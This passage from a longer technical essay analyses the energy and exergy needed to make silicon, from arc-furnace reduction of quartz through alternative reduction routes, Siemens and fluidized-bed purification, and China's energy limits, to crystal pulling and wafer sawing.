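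In carbothermic reduction, recovering the aluminum is harder than producing it. The reaction needs more than 2,000 °C, and at that temperature some of the aluminum evaporates and some combines with carbon to form aluminum carbide. As the gas cools, aluminum vapor reacts with carbon monoxide to form alumina and carbon again, so the alumina has to be reduced a second time. However, a carbothermic plant could be much more compact than an electrolytic plant with the same output, because a furnace makes metal throughout its volume, while an electrolytic cell makes it only at the surface of the cathode.

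## Silicon: reducing quartz in the arc furnace

All silicon producers use carbothermic reduction, which no aluminum smelter uses. They heat quartz with carbon in a submerged arc furnace to make metallurgical-grade silicon, which is about 98 to 99 percent pure. A large furnace is a steel pot more than 10 meters across, filled with lumps of quartz, coal, coke, charcoal and woodchips. Three carbon electrodes reach down into this charge and heat the bottom of the pot to about 2,000 °C. The quartz is usually more than 99 percent silica already, so it doesn't need a refining step like the one that turns bauxite into alumina.

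### From quartz to silicon by way of a gas

The overall reaction is

$$\mathrm{SiO_2 + 2\,C \rightarrow Si + 2\,CO}$$

A furnace can't reduce quartz to silicon with carbon in one step. *The (love & hate) role of entropy in process metallurgy* (2020) explains that carbon reacts with newly formed silicon to make silicon carbide (SiC), a hard ceramic. The carbon therefore has to turn into silicon carbide higher in the furnace, before it reaches the zone where silicon forms. *Pilot-Scale Silicon Production Using SiC as Reduction Material* (Voldsund, Wegge and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Norwegian silicon producer Elkem, lists the steps and the heat each one takes.

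In the hot zone around the electrode tips, quartz reacts with some of the silicon already there to form silicon monoxide (SiO), which is a gas at that temperature. Part of the gas then reacts with silicon carbide:

$$\mathrm{SiO_2 + Si \rightarrow 2\,SiO}, \qquad \mathrm{SiO + SiC \rightarrow 2\,Si + CO}$$

Together, these two reactions turn one unit of quartz and one of silicon carbide into one each of silicon, silicon monoxide and carbon monoxide. They absorb 212 kWh per kilomole, the amount that contains 28 kg of silicon. The silicon flows out through a taphole. The silicon monoxide rises into the cooler zone, at about 1,700 °C, where it meets carbon:

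$$\mathrm{SiO + 2\,C \rightarrow SiC + CO}$$

This releases 21 kWh and makes the silicon carbide needed in the hot zone. The net energy required is 191 kWh per kilomole, or 6.8 kWh per kilogram of silicon, the same as the 24.6 MJ/kg calculated earlier for the overall reaction.

The intermediate steps make the furnace run hotter than the overall reaction alone would require. The overall reaction becomes possible near 1,640 °C, but *The (love & hate) role of entropy* puts the threshold for the hot-zone reaction at 1,870 °C. The intermediate steps also produce gas that carries silicon upward. For every silicon atom that leaves through the taphole, another rises in this gas and is lost unless the charge captures it.

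### What escaping silicon monoxide costs

Silicon monoxide that gets through the charge burns in the air above it into a fine silica dust, which plants sell to concrete makers. *Emerging Technologies for Decarbonizing Silicon Production* (Hoover, Bell and Rippy, 2024) reports that some furnaces recover up to 90 percent of their silicon. The Research Council of Norway's *ESiP*, a project summary from the 2010s, gives 80 percent as typical.

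Losing a molecule of silicon monoxide wastes almost as much energy as it takes to make an atom of silicon, because removing the first oxygen atom from quartz takes most of the energy. By the reaction heats above, turning a kilomole of quartz into silicon monoxide absorbs about 178 kWh, 93 percent of the 191 kWh needed to reduce it to silicon. Each kilogram of silicon lost this way wastes about 7.6 kWh, including the heat in the escaping gas.

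Voldsund and colleagues calculate that a furnace with no heat loss would need 8.4 kWh of electricity per kilogram of silicon at full yield, 9.2 at 90 percent yield and 10.3 at 80 percent. Elkem's pilot furnace used 34 kWh/kg in its first campaign, when the yield was only 48 percent. About half of that was lost as heat, as the researchers expected for such a small furnace. The other 16.7 kWh/kg matches the calculated requirement for a 48 percent yield.

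Catching the gas is hard because silicon monoxide can also condense back into quartz and silicon. This recovers the silicon but releases four times as much heat as the reaction with carbon. The extra heat warms the upper zone, which then catches less gas, and the sticky condensate binds the charge into a crust. Adding carbon helps only up to a point, since the surplus builds up in the furnace as silicon carbide. Operators therefore choose carbon materials that react readily with the gas and regularly break up the crust with long rods.

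### The energy balance

Hoover and colleagues give 11 to 13 kWh of electricity per kilogram of silicon. Chinese trade figures are similar. The metals-price company SMM gives 12 to 13 kWh/kg as normal in *Silicon Costs Vary a Lot due to Different Electricity Prices*, and uses 12 for plants in Yunnan and Sichuan in *Electricity Prices Rise While Silicon Prices Remain Low* (2024). Well-run large furnaces get down to about 10.5. A reasonable middle figure is 12 kWh/kg, though these are typical values rather than meter readings from named plants.

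The carbon contains about as much energy as the electricity. The overall reaction needs 0.86 kg of carbon per kilogram of silicon, or 0.93 kg at 85 percent yield. Hoover and colleagues report direct emissions of 4.7 to 5 kg of carbon dioxide per kilogram of silicon, which implies that plants use more, about 1.3 kg of carbon with a fuel value of 12 kWh. The extra carbon includes tar and gas that boil out of the coal and wood, lumps that burn at the top of the charge, and the electrodes, which wear away.

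The table follows the energy through a furnace with 85 percent yield.

| Energy per kg of silicon | kWh |
|---|---|
| **In** | |
| Electricity | 12.0 |
| Carbon that takes part in the reactions | 8.5 |
| Other carbon | 3.5 |
| Total | 24.0 |
| **Out** | |
| Chemical energy of the silicon | 9.0 |
| Heat in the liquid silicon | 0.9 |
| Cooling water, furnace walls and power supply | 2.3 |
| Carbon monoxide, as fuel | 6.1 |
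| Silicon monoxide, as fuel | 1.4 |
| Heat in these gases as they leave the charge | 0.8 |
| Other carbon, burned without reducing quartz | 3.5 |
| Total | 24.0 |

The last four outputs leave in the off-gas, the hot exhaust from the furnace hood, and total 11.8 kWh/kg, or 49 percent of the input. In *Influence of carbothermic reduction on submerged arc furnace energy efficiency*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2016) found a share of 47 to 55 percent. Their case study also implies that electricity supplied only about 43 percent of the energy entering the furnace, so the table's even split between electricity and carbon may understate carbon's share. One possible reason is that the table leaves out the hydrogen in coal and wood.

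The arc furnace uses 24 kWh (86 MJ) per kg of silicon, 2.8 times the minimum of 8.47 kWh/kg set by the Gibbs free energy. It makes 1 kg of silicon per day for each kilowatt it draws, about the same as for aluminum.

The furnace's electricity use alone is only 1.4 times the floor, but this comparison makes the furnace look more efficient than it is because it leaves out the energy supplied by carbon. By this measure, a perfect furnace would appear to break the second law of thermodynamics, since it would use 8.4 kWh/kg of electricity, slightly less than the floor, while also consuming carbon worth 7.8 kWh.

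Power recovery makes the comparison more misleading. At Elkem's Salten works in northern Norway, a power plant running on furnace heat recovers 28 percent of the electricity the furnaces use, according to Elkem (2022). At that rate, a furnace using 12 kWh/kg would recover 3.4 kWh/kg, for a net use of 8.6 kWh/kg. It would seem to have almost no room for improvement, although it would still be using 20.6 kWh/kg of electricity and carbon together.

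### Exergy studies of working furnaces

Takla, Kamfjord and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem in *Energy and exergy analysis of the silicon production process* by counting the exergy of everything that enters the furnace. They compared an ideal furnace, which has pure ingredients and no side reactions, to an industrial furnace both with and without power production from its off-gas. The study counts electricity as it arrives at the plant. According to *The (love & hate) role of entropy*, the efficiency falls to 0.18 if the electricity comes from coal and losses at the power station are included.

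| Exergy efficiency | Without power from off-gas | With power from off-gas |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial furnace | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Ideal furnace | 0.51 | 0.71 |

At an efficiency of 0.33, the furnace takes in three times the exergy that ends up in the silicon, close to the ratio of 2.8 from the energy balance. The ideal furnace reaches only 0.51 because it still gives off carbon monoxide, a good fuel. Dividing the Gibbs floor (8.47) by the ideal furnace's electricity and carbon (16.2) gives a similar figure, 0.52.

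Other furnaces are no more efficient. *Exergy based efficiency indicators for the silicon furnace* (Børset, Kolbeinsen and colleagues, 2015) found an efficiency of 0.30 for another furnace with each of two mixtures of carbon materials. Chen and colleagues found 0.27 to 0.35. *The (love & hate) role of entropy* suggests around 0.7 for the best available technology with energy recovery, but that is almost the figure for the ideal furnace. Even recovery on the scale of Salten's would bring a typical furnace only to between 0.4 and 0.5, depending on how the recovered power is credited.

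Burning the by-product gases and letting hot off-gas escape waste the most exergy. According to Børset and colleagues, off-gas at 800 °C still holds about a quarter of the exergy that went in, or 6 to 7 kWh/kg for a typical furnace. Salten's 3.4 kWh/kg would be roughly half of that. The heat content of off-gas overstates what a power plant could recover. *Energy distribution in HC FeMn and SiMn production* (Larssen, Tangstad and Kero, 2019) cites an analysis of an Icelandic furnace making ferrosilicon, an alloy of silicon and iron. Its off-gas carried 45.5 MW, of which only 18.4 MW was available as work.

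The gas also comes in bursts, which makes steam production swing so sharply that operators have to throttle the steam, wasting some of its exergy. *Thermal energy storage for increased waste heat recovery* examines adding a steam tank to a Norwegian plant to even out the flow.

Much less energy can be recovered from the liquid silicon. *Energy Dissipation and Recovery in the Context of Silicon Production* (2015), a doctoral thesis, describes a test that placed a thermoelectric generator, which turns heat directly into electricity, above silicon during casting. The generator covered a quarter of a square meter and produced at most about 40 watts.

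### Closed furnaces and two-stage reduction

A closed furnace would collect the carbon monoxide before it burned. Most silicon furnaces stay open or partly open because workers need to reach the charge, and because silicon monoxide would condense in the gas ducts and clog them. *The (love & hate) role of entropy* calls closed furnaces unproven.

The energy gain might also be modest if the collected gas were used only to make electricity. An engine that turned 40 percent of the carbon monoxide's 6.1 kWh/kg into electricity would deliver 2.4 kWh/kg, less than Salten's system would recover from burned gas. The collected gas is more useful as a source of new carbon.

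Elkem is trying to get most of this benefit by splitting the process in two. One reactor makes silicon carbide from quartz and carbon, and about two-thirds of the carbon leaves as concentrated carbon monoxide. An arc furnace then makes silicon from the carbide and more quartz. Elkem has run five short campaigns in the pilot arc furnace, at about 130 kW. In the best one, silicon carbide supplied about 60 percent of the carbon needed, and the furnace used 11.8 kWh/kg with a yield of about 90 percent.

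The first campaign, without carbide, used 34 kWh/kg, but its yield was poor partly because the crew had not yet worked out how to charge and stoke the furnace. The later figure also excludes making the carbide, which takes at least another 3.6 kWh of heat per kilogram of silicon. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show that the new process needs only a third of the energy of the old one. Splitting the overall reaction into steps doesn't change its minimum energy, so any saving has to come from using the carbon monoxide, losing less heat or raising the yield.

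The two-stage process would help more if an industry had to make its own carbon. Elkem plans to combine the off-gas with hydrogen to make methane, then crack the methane into solid carbon and hydrogen. For a conventional furnace, this would consume at least 0.29 kg of hydrogen per kilogram of silicon. At the HYBRIT electrolyser's rating of 55 kWh per kilogram of hydrogen, making that hydrogen would take 15.8 kWh per kilogram of silicon, more than the furnace itself uses. The two-stage process would need a third less hydrogen, or 10.5 kWh per kilogram of silicon, because carbon monoxide has less oxygen to remove than carbon dioxide. These figures exclude the heat needed to crack the methane.

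Hydrogen can't simply replace the carbon in the furnace, because its reaction with quartz doesn't produce the gain in entropy that lets carbon work at high temperatures. Hydrogen is already a gas, and the reaction makes only one molecule of steam for each molecule of hydrogen it uses. Hoover and colleagues put the minimum temperature for reducing quartz with hydrogen above 2,400 °C.

### Aluminum as the reductant

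Aluminum holds oxygen more tightly than silicon does, so it can take the oxygen from quartz:

$$\mathrm{3\,SiO_2 + 4\,Al \rightarrow 3\,Si + 2\,Al_2O_3}$$

The European project SisAl dissolves quartz in molten lime slag and reduces it with aluminum at about 1,650 °C, in a reaction that releases heat. *Silicon via aluminothermic reduction of quartz in slag*, from the EU research service CORDIS, reports that the project has made silicon at a scale above 100 kg. A project researcher says in Norwegian SciTech News' *Green production of silicon is just around the corner* (2023) that the process takes a third of the usual energy per tonne and uses 97 to 99 percent of the quartz, partly because it can take powder.

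A third of the usual electricity would be about 4 kWh/kg, and that can't include the energy to make the aluminum. Each kilogram of silicon consumes 1.28 kg of aluminum, and the minimum work to make that much from alumina is 10.4 kWh. Even with good practice at the refinery and smelter, new aluminum would take 27 kWh per kilogram of silicon, which is more than the whole arc furnace route uses.

SisAl avoids this by using scrap and dross, the mixture of metal and oxide that forms on molten aluminum. Dross is a sensible reductant, but remelting clean scrap to replace new aluminum usually saves more energy than using it to reduce quartz. A fast-growing industry would soon run out of both.

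The alumina by-product contains just enough aluminum to replace what the reaction uses, so a plant could send it back to the smelter and skip the bauxite refinery. At 13.0 kWh of electricity and 3.9 kWh of carbon per kilogram of aluminum, this loop would take about 21.7 kWh per kilogram of silicon, slightly less than the arc furnace. That figure excludes the energy needed to separate the alumina from the lime slag, which could cancel the advantage.

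### Electrolysis of silica

An electrolytic cell could split quartz into silicon and oxygen without any carbon. Jahrsengene and Osen (2026), in *Electrowinning of Silicon using SiO2*, calculate that an ideal cell at 1,000 °C would need 9.55 kWh/kg with an inert anode, or 5.63 with a carbon anode, not counting the carbon. Each silicon atom takes four electrons, so the electricity use is

$$E = \frac{3.82\,V}{\eta}\ \text{kWh/kg}$$

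The estimate of about 14 kWh/kg for a realistic cell assumes 3 volts and 80 percent current efficiency. Experiments with oxygen-producing anodes in fluoride salts have needed 3.4 to 4.2 volts, which would mean 16 to 20 kWh/kg at the same current efficiency.

Some published figures are much lower. Hoover and colleagues cite a claim of 7 to 9 kWh/kg for a laboratory cell with a titanium oxide anode at 850 °C. The minimum electrical work at that temperature is about 7.0 kWh/kg, so the low end would require a cell with almost no losses and a furnace supplying the remaining heat, with that heat left out of the figure. Jahrsengene and Osen warn that some anodes react at a lower voltage than oxygen production requires, which can make a cell look more efficient than it is.

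Jahrsengene and Osen expect electrolysis to use more energy than the arc furnace, but they compare its 14 kWh/kg with only the furnace's electricity, 11 to 13 kWh/kg, and leave out the energy in the furnace's carbon. That comparison is useful for a company that buys cheap coal and expensive power. An industry that has to supply all its own energy should compare 14 kWh/kg with the furnace's total of 24 kWh/kg, which includes the carbon. Electrolysis could then save around 40 percent.

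It is a long way from doing so. Below its melting point, silicon comes out as a solid that conducts poorly, grows slowly and has salt stuck to it. Above the melting point, the cell needs a molten oxide bath, and liquid silicon floats on the bath instead of sinking as iron does. A 1981 experiment with molten oxide used more than 300 kWh/kg. In *Towards CO2-free metal production*, Jahrsengene (2026) describes the silicon work in a Norwegian project that runs until 2028 as still in its start-up phase, with researchers studying the electrode reaction and how fast quartz dissolves.

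The table puts the routes on the same delivered basis. Only the first two rows describe equipment in commercial use.

| Route | Electricity, kWh/kg | Carbon, kWh/kg | Total, kWh/kg | Multiple of the Gibbs floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc furnace | 12.0 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 2.8 |
| Arc furnace with power recovery like Salten's | 8.6 (net) | 12.0 | 20.6 | 2.4 |
| Arc furnace, carbon remade with hydrogen | 22.5–27.8 | – | 22.5–27.8 | 2.7–3.3 |
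| Reduction with aluminum, alumina recycled | 16.7 | 5.0 | 21.7 | 2.6 |
| Electrolysis with an inert anode | 14 | – | 14 | 1.7 |

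## Silicon: purification for solar cells and chips

Silicon leaves the arc furnace about 98 to 99 percent pure, good enough for alloys but not for electronics. Single-crystal solar cells need polysilicon that is at least 99.9999999 percent pure, and chips need one or two more nines, according to Bernreuter Research's *Why the Siemens process is still the prevailing technology to manufacture polysilicon*. Purifying silicon that contains 1.5 percent impurities takes at least 0.0019 kWh/kg, the minimum work of separation given earlier. The average Chinese plant making polysilicon rods used about 60 kWh/kg in 2024, some 30,000 times the minimum and two and a half times the energy the arc furnace used to make the silicon.

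### The Siemens process

Most polysilicon comes from the Siemens process, which the German companies Siemens and Wacker developed in the 1950s. It turns solid silicon into a liquid compound, distills the liquid, and turns it back into solid silicon.

Plants first grind metallurgical-grade silicon into small particles and react them with hydrogen chloride at about 300 °C:

$$\mathrm{Si + 3\,HCl \rightarrow SiHCl_3 + H_2}$$

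The product, trichlorosilane, boils at 31.8 °C. Most impurities form compounds with different boiling points, so tall distillation columns can separate them from it.

The purified vapor then flows with hydrogen into a steel bell jar that contains thin rods of pure silicon. An electric current heats the rods to about 1,100 °C, and at their surface the reaction runs in reverse:

$$\mathrm{SiHCl_3 + H_2 \rightarrow Si + 3\,HCl}$$

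Silicon builds up until the rods are 15 to 18 centimeters thick. Workers then open the reactor, take out the rods and break them into chunks.

Much of the silicon in the gas doesn't deposit and leaves the reactor as unreacted trichlorosilane and silicon tetrachloride (SiCl₄), mixed with hydrogen and hydrogen chloride. The plant cools and separates this mixture, then returns the hydrogen to the reactor and the hydrogen chloride to the first step. Most plants turn the tetrachloride back into trichlorosilane by reacting it with hydrogen and more metallurgical-grade silicon. Because so much is recycled, a kilogram of polysilicon takes only 1.07 kg of metallurgical-grade silicon, according to the technology roadmap of China's solar industry association, *中国光伏产业发展路线图* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025).

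### Electricity for each step

Brailovsky, Gervais and Nold (2025), in *Analysis of the Electricity Consumption for the Production of Electronic-Grade Polysilicon*, break down the electricity use of a solar-grade plant. They work at Fraunhofer ISE, a German solar research institute. Wacker, which makes polysilicon and so has an interest in the result, commissioned the study. Several of the figures come from the institute's unpublished data.

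| Step, solar grade, 2023 | Electricity, kWh/kg |
|---|---|
| Making trichlorosilane | 9 |
| Distillation | 0 (runs on waste heat) |
| Deposition on the rods | 35–45 |
| Gas recovery, hydrogen production, scrubbers and utilities | 16 |
| Total | 60–70 |

The Chinese averages for 2024 are similar for deposition and lower for the rest. Liu and colleagues give 54.5 kWh/kg for the whole plant, including 41.5 for deposition and 3.5 for converting the tetrachloride, which leaves 9.5 for everything else.

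Distillation needs a lot of heat, but the deposition reactors supply it, so distillation needs no electricity of its own. Brailovsky and colleagues say that plants can recover 70 to 85 percent of the energy that goes into deposition, and the Chinese average in 2024 was 82 percent. Deposition uses 41.5 kWh of electricity per kilogram of silicon, so recovering 82 percent yields 34 kWh of heat. This saves steam that the plant would otherwise have to buy or make, but it doesn't reduce the 41.5 kWh of electricity the plant must supply.

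Making steam this way also wastes most of the electricity's capacity to do work. If the heat arrives at 150 °C, only 30 percent of it is exergy, so 34 kWh of electricity becomes heat that could do at most about 10 kWh of work.

### Why the gap is so large

An ideal separator would remove only the impurities, which make up 1.5 percent of the atoms. The Siemens process instead chemically converts all the silicon, separates it from the impurities and deposits it as a new solid.

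The chemistry needs little energy. Standard thermochemical data show that forming trichlorosilane releases about 2.2 kWh per kilogram of silicon, and that deposition absorbs the same amount. But the heat is released at 300 °C and deposition needs it at 1,100 °C, so the plant has to use electricity to supply the heat for deposition. Heating the silicon to 1,100 °C takes another 0.3 kWh/kg. The deposition reaction and this heating together account for 2.5 of the 41.5 kWh/kg used in deposition.

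The other 39 kWh/kg leaves as heat, in the exhaust gas and as radiation from the rods. A silicon surface at 1,100 °C radiates roughly 140 kilowatts per square meter, and silicon builds up on it slowly. If a rod's diameter grows by 1.9 mm an hour, the rate that Brailovsky and colleagues give for solar-grade silicon, each square meter gains about 2.2 kg of silicon an hour. At that rate, a rod alone in a cold, black vessel would radiate about 64 kWh for every kilogram it gained. Real reactors use less because they hold many rods, which radiate partly onto one another.

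Reflective walls help for the same reason. TaiyangNews' *Energy And Scale Reshape Polysilicon Manufacturing* reports that improved reactors, including silver-plated ones, cut power consumption by more than half, but it gives no baseline. The saving for the whole plant would be smaller, because a reactor that loses half as much heat also sends half as much to the distillation columns. A plant that was using all of that heat would have to make up the difference with steam.

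### Solar-grade polysilicon since 2018

Electricity use for solar-grade polysilicon fell from 71 kWh/kg in 2018 to 66.5 in 2020, 60 in 2022 and 54.5 in 2024, an average drop of 2.75 kWh/kg a year. Brailovsky and colleagues attribute part of the recent decline to the growing share of fluidized-bed reactors, which use less electricity. But the 2024 figure, from the Chinese roadmap, covers only rods, so rod plants must have improved too. Liu and colleagues credit larger reactors, thicker starting rods and steadier operation.

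The best plants use much less energy per kilogram than the average. Fang (2026), an analyst at the consultancy InfoLink, puts most of the leading Chinese producers' plants at 48 to 50 kWh/kg. Tongwei, one of the largest producers, reported 46 kWh/kg for 2024, according to OPIS's *China Tightens Energy Standards for Polysilicon, Wafers*. The roadmap projected that the average would not reach 49 kWh/kg until 2030.

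Total energy use is higher than electricity use because many plants also buy steam. Chinese statistics express the total in kilograms of coal equivalent (kgce), each worth 8.14 kWh. In 2024 the average for rods was 7.4 kgce/kg, or 60 kWh/kg. SMM's *Major Policy! Energy Consumption for PV Polysilicon, Rod Pulling, and Slicing Tightened* (2025) gives a lower average of 6.69 kgce/kg for the same year, apparently because it counts only electricity, which was almost exactly that amount (54.5 kWh/kg). The 5.7 kWh/kg difference between the two averages matches the heat in the 7.7 kg of steam that an average plant bought for each kilogram of silicon.

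*光伏业“十五五”求变* (Zhang, 2026) reports that polysilicon makers cut steam use by 62 percent from 2021 to 2025, electricity use by 21 percent and total energy use by 28 percent. Some plants now buy no steam. Heat recovery can't contribute much more, since the roadmap projects that it will rise only from 82 to 83 percent by 2030.

OPIS reports average total energy use of 6.8 kgce/kg for 2025 and a projected 6.5 kgce/kg, or 53 kWh/kg, for 2026. These averages probably overstate the energy the equipment needs at full load. Chinese polysilicon plants used only about a third of their capacity in the first half of 2026, and Fang lists higher utilization among the ways producers can lower energy use per kilogram.

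### Electronic-grade polysilicon

Chips need purer silicon than solar cells do, with a smoother surface. The strictest electronic grade allows one atom of phosphorus, arsenic or antimony for every 33 billion silicon atoms, compared with one in 200 million for solar grade.

Electronic-grade silicon takes more energy mostly because its rods are grown more slowly. Operators feed the reactor a gas with less trichlorosilane and keep the hydrogen chloride low, so that temperature and growth stay even across each rod. The rods then grow at about 1 mm an hour instead of 1.9 but lose heat just as fast, so each kilogram takes nearly twice as much electricity. Brailovsky and colleagues put deposition at about 66 kWh/kg for electronic grade, compared with 35 for a good solar-grade reactor. The 66 is almost exactly 35 multiplied by 1.9, so it appears to be scaled from the solar-grade figure rather than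 measured.

Electronic-grade plants also start with purer silicon and distill the trichlorosilane five times instead of three, but waste heat supplies the energy for the extra distillation. Etching the chunks with acid adds about 1 kWh/kg. With 25 kWh/kg for the other steps, the total is 92 kWh/kg, compared with 60 kWh/kg for solar grade.

Company reports imply higher figures. Brailovsky and colleagues divided the electricity use of Wacker and the American producer Hemlock by estimated output, subtracted the share for solar grade and got 102 to 124 kWh/kg. That assumes 90 percent of each company's electricity went into polysilicon. If all of it did, the range would be 124 to 166 kWh/kg, so the result depends on a guess about what else the factories make. The study's final estimate for 2025 is 92 to 124 kWh/kg, and up to 200 for special products.

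Removing all the elements that control its conductivity from solar-grade silicon would take, at minimum, about 0.01 joules per kilogram. The extra 32 kWh/kg in the process estimate is 115 million joules per kilogram.

Chipmaking uses a small part of the world's polysilicon. Hemlock, Wacker and REC Silicon together made about 25,000 tonnes of electronic-grade polysilicon in 2024, while China made 1.82 million tonnes of all grades.

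### Fluidized-bed reactors

A fluidized-bed reactor grows silicon on loose grains instead of rods. Gas enters the bottom of a vertical tube fast enough to keep small seed particles afloat, and silicon deposits on them until they are heavy enough to sink. The plant can draw off the finished granules without stopping, whereas a Siemens reactor has to shut down for every harvest. Large plants feed the tube with silane, which breaks down at 650 to 700 °C:

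$$\mathrm{SiH_4 \rightarrow Si + 2\,H_2}$$

This greatly reduces heat loss, because a surface at 700 °C radiates a quarter as much heat as one at 1,100 °C, and only the wall of the tube loses heat to the outside. Silicon also has far more surface to deposit on, since a kilogram of 1-millimeter grains has over 200 times the area of a kilogram of 15-centimeter rod. Bernreuter Research estimates that heating the reactor takes a tenth of the electricity that a conventional rod reactor uses.

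Making the silane offsets part of this saving. Four molecules of trichlorosilane yield one of silane and three of silicon tetrachloride, which the plant has to convert back into trichlorosilane. All of that liquid passes through distillation columns, which the plant can't heat with energy from 1,100 °C rods as a rod plant can. Liu and colleagues report that granular silicon takes 55 to 68 percent less electricity than rods but about three times as much purchased steam.

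Electricity figures alone therefore understate the energy the process uses. The Chinese producer GCL announced in 2024 that its granular silicon took 13.8 kWh/kg of electricity. OPIS converts this to 1.70 kg of coal equivalent per kg (kgce/kg) and concludes that it is well below China's new energy limits, but those limits also count steam. Fang puts the total for granular silicon at 3.7 to 4.2 kgce/kg, or 30 to 34 kWh/kg. If the process uses three times as much steam as an average rod plant, the steam would add about 18 kWh/kg, which accounts for the difference between Fang's total and GCL's figure.

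Making granular silicon takes 35 to 43 percent less total energy than the 53 kWh/kg projected for rods in 2026. GCL estimates that producing 480,000 tonnes of granules a year instead of rods would save 19.5 billion kWh. That is 41 kWh/kg, the same as the difference between GCL's own electricity use and the 2024 average for rods. With steam included, the saving is closer to 20 kWh/kg against the 2026 average.

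Fluidized beds compare better with rod plants if heat is easier to get than electricity. If the steam is at 200 °C, where 37 percent of heat is exergy, granular silicon at GCL's electricity figure uses about 20 kWh/kg of exergy, compared with 57 kWh/kg for the average rod plant in 2024. An industry that could collect steam heat directly from sunlight would therefore gain more from fluidized beds than the delivered-energy figures suggest.

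Granules made up only 14.4 percent of the market in 2024, and the roadmap projects a share of 23.9 percent by 2030. In 2020 Bernreuter Research identified the main obstacles as patents, the difficulty of scaling up the gas flow, the liners that keep the tube from contaminating the silicon, and the silicon lost as unusable dust. Dust may now be less of an obstacle, because both processes consumed 1.07 kg of silicon per kilogram of product in 2024.

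### China's energy limits

The Standardization Administration of China's *Norm of energy consumption per unit products of polysilicon and germanium* (2026) sets legal limits on the total energy that plants can use per kilogram of solar-grade polysilicon, starting January 1, 2027. Regulators issued it on June 27, 2026. Existing production lines must meet Grade 3, and new or expanded ones must meet Grade 2.

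| Limit | Rods from trichlorosilane, kgce/kg | kWh/kg | Granules from silane, kgce/kg | kWh/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 1 | 5.0 | 40.7 | 3.6 | 29.3 |
| Grade 2, new lines | 5.5 | 44.8 | 4.0 | 32.5 |
| Grade 3, existing lines | 6.3 | 51.3 | 4.6 | 37.4 |

The previous Grade 3 limit for rods was 10.5 kgce/kg, or 85 kWh/kg, according to OPIS's *China Tightens Polysilicon Energy Standards, Industry Split on Impact*.

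The standard covers everything from raw materials entering the site to the product entering the warehouse, including offices, canteens and staff dormitories. It leaves out the arc furnace that made the silicon. It counts a kilowatt-hour of electricity as 3.6 MJ, so the limits are close to delivered energy, but its reference values for purchased water, nitrogen and compressed air include the fuel burned at the power station.

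A plant could lower its reported energy use by buying intermediate materials instead of making them, so the standard adds a fixed amount of energy per unit of each material bought. Purchased hydrogen counts as 0.60 kgce per cubic meter, or 54 kWh/kg, almost the same as the rating of HYBRIT's electrolysers. Purchased silane counts as 2.0 kgce/kg, or 18.6 kWh per kilogram of silicon it contains. If that is a fair figure, more than half of the energy for granular silicon goes into making the silane.

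The rod limit is close to what many plants already achieve. pv magazine's *China adopts tougher mandatory energy limits for polysilicon plants* (2026) cites an industry estimate that 84 percent of capacity could meet a limit of 6.4 kgce/kg but only 45 percent could meet 6.3, which is just 0.8 kWh/kg lower. Fang estimates that about 60 percent of rod capacity already complies, but leaves out idle plants, many of which are old and inefficient.

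Low electricity use doesn't guarantee compliance. A plant that uses 50 kWh/kg of electricity has only 1.3 kWh/kg left under the limit for steam and everything else. If electricity were 90 percent of its energy use, as in the average plant, its total would be 55.6 kWh/kg, which is over the limit. The leading plants, at 48 to 50 kWh/kg of electricity, can pass only if they buy much less steam than average.

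### Metallurgical purification

Producers can also clean silicon without turning it into a gas. To make upgraded metallurgical-grade silicon, they melt it under vacuum, blow reactive gases through the melt or treat it with slag. They also leach crushed silicon with acid, or freeze the melt slowly from one end so that impurities stay in the liquid.

Slow freezing removes metals from silicon very well. The iron concentration in the solid is only about one hundred-thousandth of that in the liquid next to it. For phosphorus the fraction is about 35 percent and for boron about 80 percent, so freezing removes little of either, and both strongly affect how silicon conducts electricity. Vacuum can draw off phosphorus and slag can absorb boron, but each treatment leaves some behind.

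Bernreuter Research says these methods use much less energy than the Siemens process but gives no figure. Heating and melting silicon takes at least 0.85 kWh/kg, so even several rounds of melting could take far less than 60 kWh/kg in a well-insulated furnace. The product reached 99.999 percent purity at first and 99.9999 percent later. Even the later product contained at least a thousand times as much impurity as the polysilicon used for single-crystal cells.

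Multicrystalline solar cells made from upgraded silicon eventually matched the efficiency of those made from ordinary polysilicon. By then, cheap polysilicon had removed most of the cost advantage, and the market was moving to single-crystal cells, which need purer material. The last commercial producer of upgraded silicon, REC Solar Norway, stopped production in the spring of 2020. An industry limited by energy instead of money might accept a less efficient cell to save a large amount of purification energy, but nobody has shown how well today's cell designs would work with upgraded silicon.

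### Crystal growth and sawing

Polysilicon consists of many small crystals, but most solar cells and chips need a single crystal. Manufacturers melt the polysilicon in a crucible, touch a seed crystal to the surface and slowly pull the seed upward, so that the liquid freezes onto it as one large crystal.

Pulling solar crystals and trimming them into square blocks took an average of 22.3 kWh/kg in China in 2024, 26 times the minimum for heating and melting the silicon. As in deposition, growth is slow and the furnace loses heat throughout. New Chinese rules limit existing lines to 2.58 kg of coal equivalent per kg, or 21.0 kWh/kg, which is below the 2024 average, and set the top grade at 15.5 kWh/kg, according to TaiyangNews' *China Tightens Energy Standards For Solar Manufacturing* (2026).

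Each kilogram of finished block takes 1.06 kg of polysilicon. Diamond-coated wires then saw the block into wafers, using 0.079 kWh per wafer, or 5.5 kWh per kilogram of block.

The silicon lost in sawing matters more than the electricity for the saws. A kilogram of block yields about 69 of the most common wafers, which are 182 mm wide and 130 micrometers thick. Each contains 10 grams of silicon, so the wafers hold 0.69 kg and the other 0.31 kg becomes dust, end pieces and rejects. The loss equals 58 micrometers of silicon per wafer, almost half the wafer's thickness.

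The losses in each step increase the amount of silicon that every earlier step has to process:

| Step | Silicon processed per kg in wafers, kg | Energy per kg processed, kWh | Energy per kg in wafers, kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arc furnace | 1.64 | 24.0 | 39 |
| Purification, average rods in 2024 | 1.53 | 60 | 92 |
| Crystal pulling | 1.45 | 22.3 | 32 |
| Sawing | 1.45 | 5.5 | 8 |
| Total | | | 171 |

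Making silicon wafers takes 171 kWh per kg of silicon in the wafers, 20 times the Gibbs floor. One kilowatt running for a day makes 0.14 kg of silicon in wafers, or about 14 wafers, compared with 1 kg of metallurgical-grade silicon. About 50 of the 171 kWh goes into making silicon that is then lost in sawing. Switching to granular silicon at 32 kWh/kg and meeting the top grade for crystal pulling and sawing would lower the total to about 115 kWh/kg, with silicon losses unchanged.

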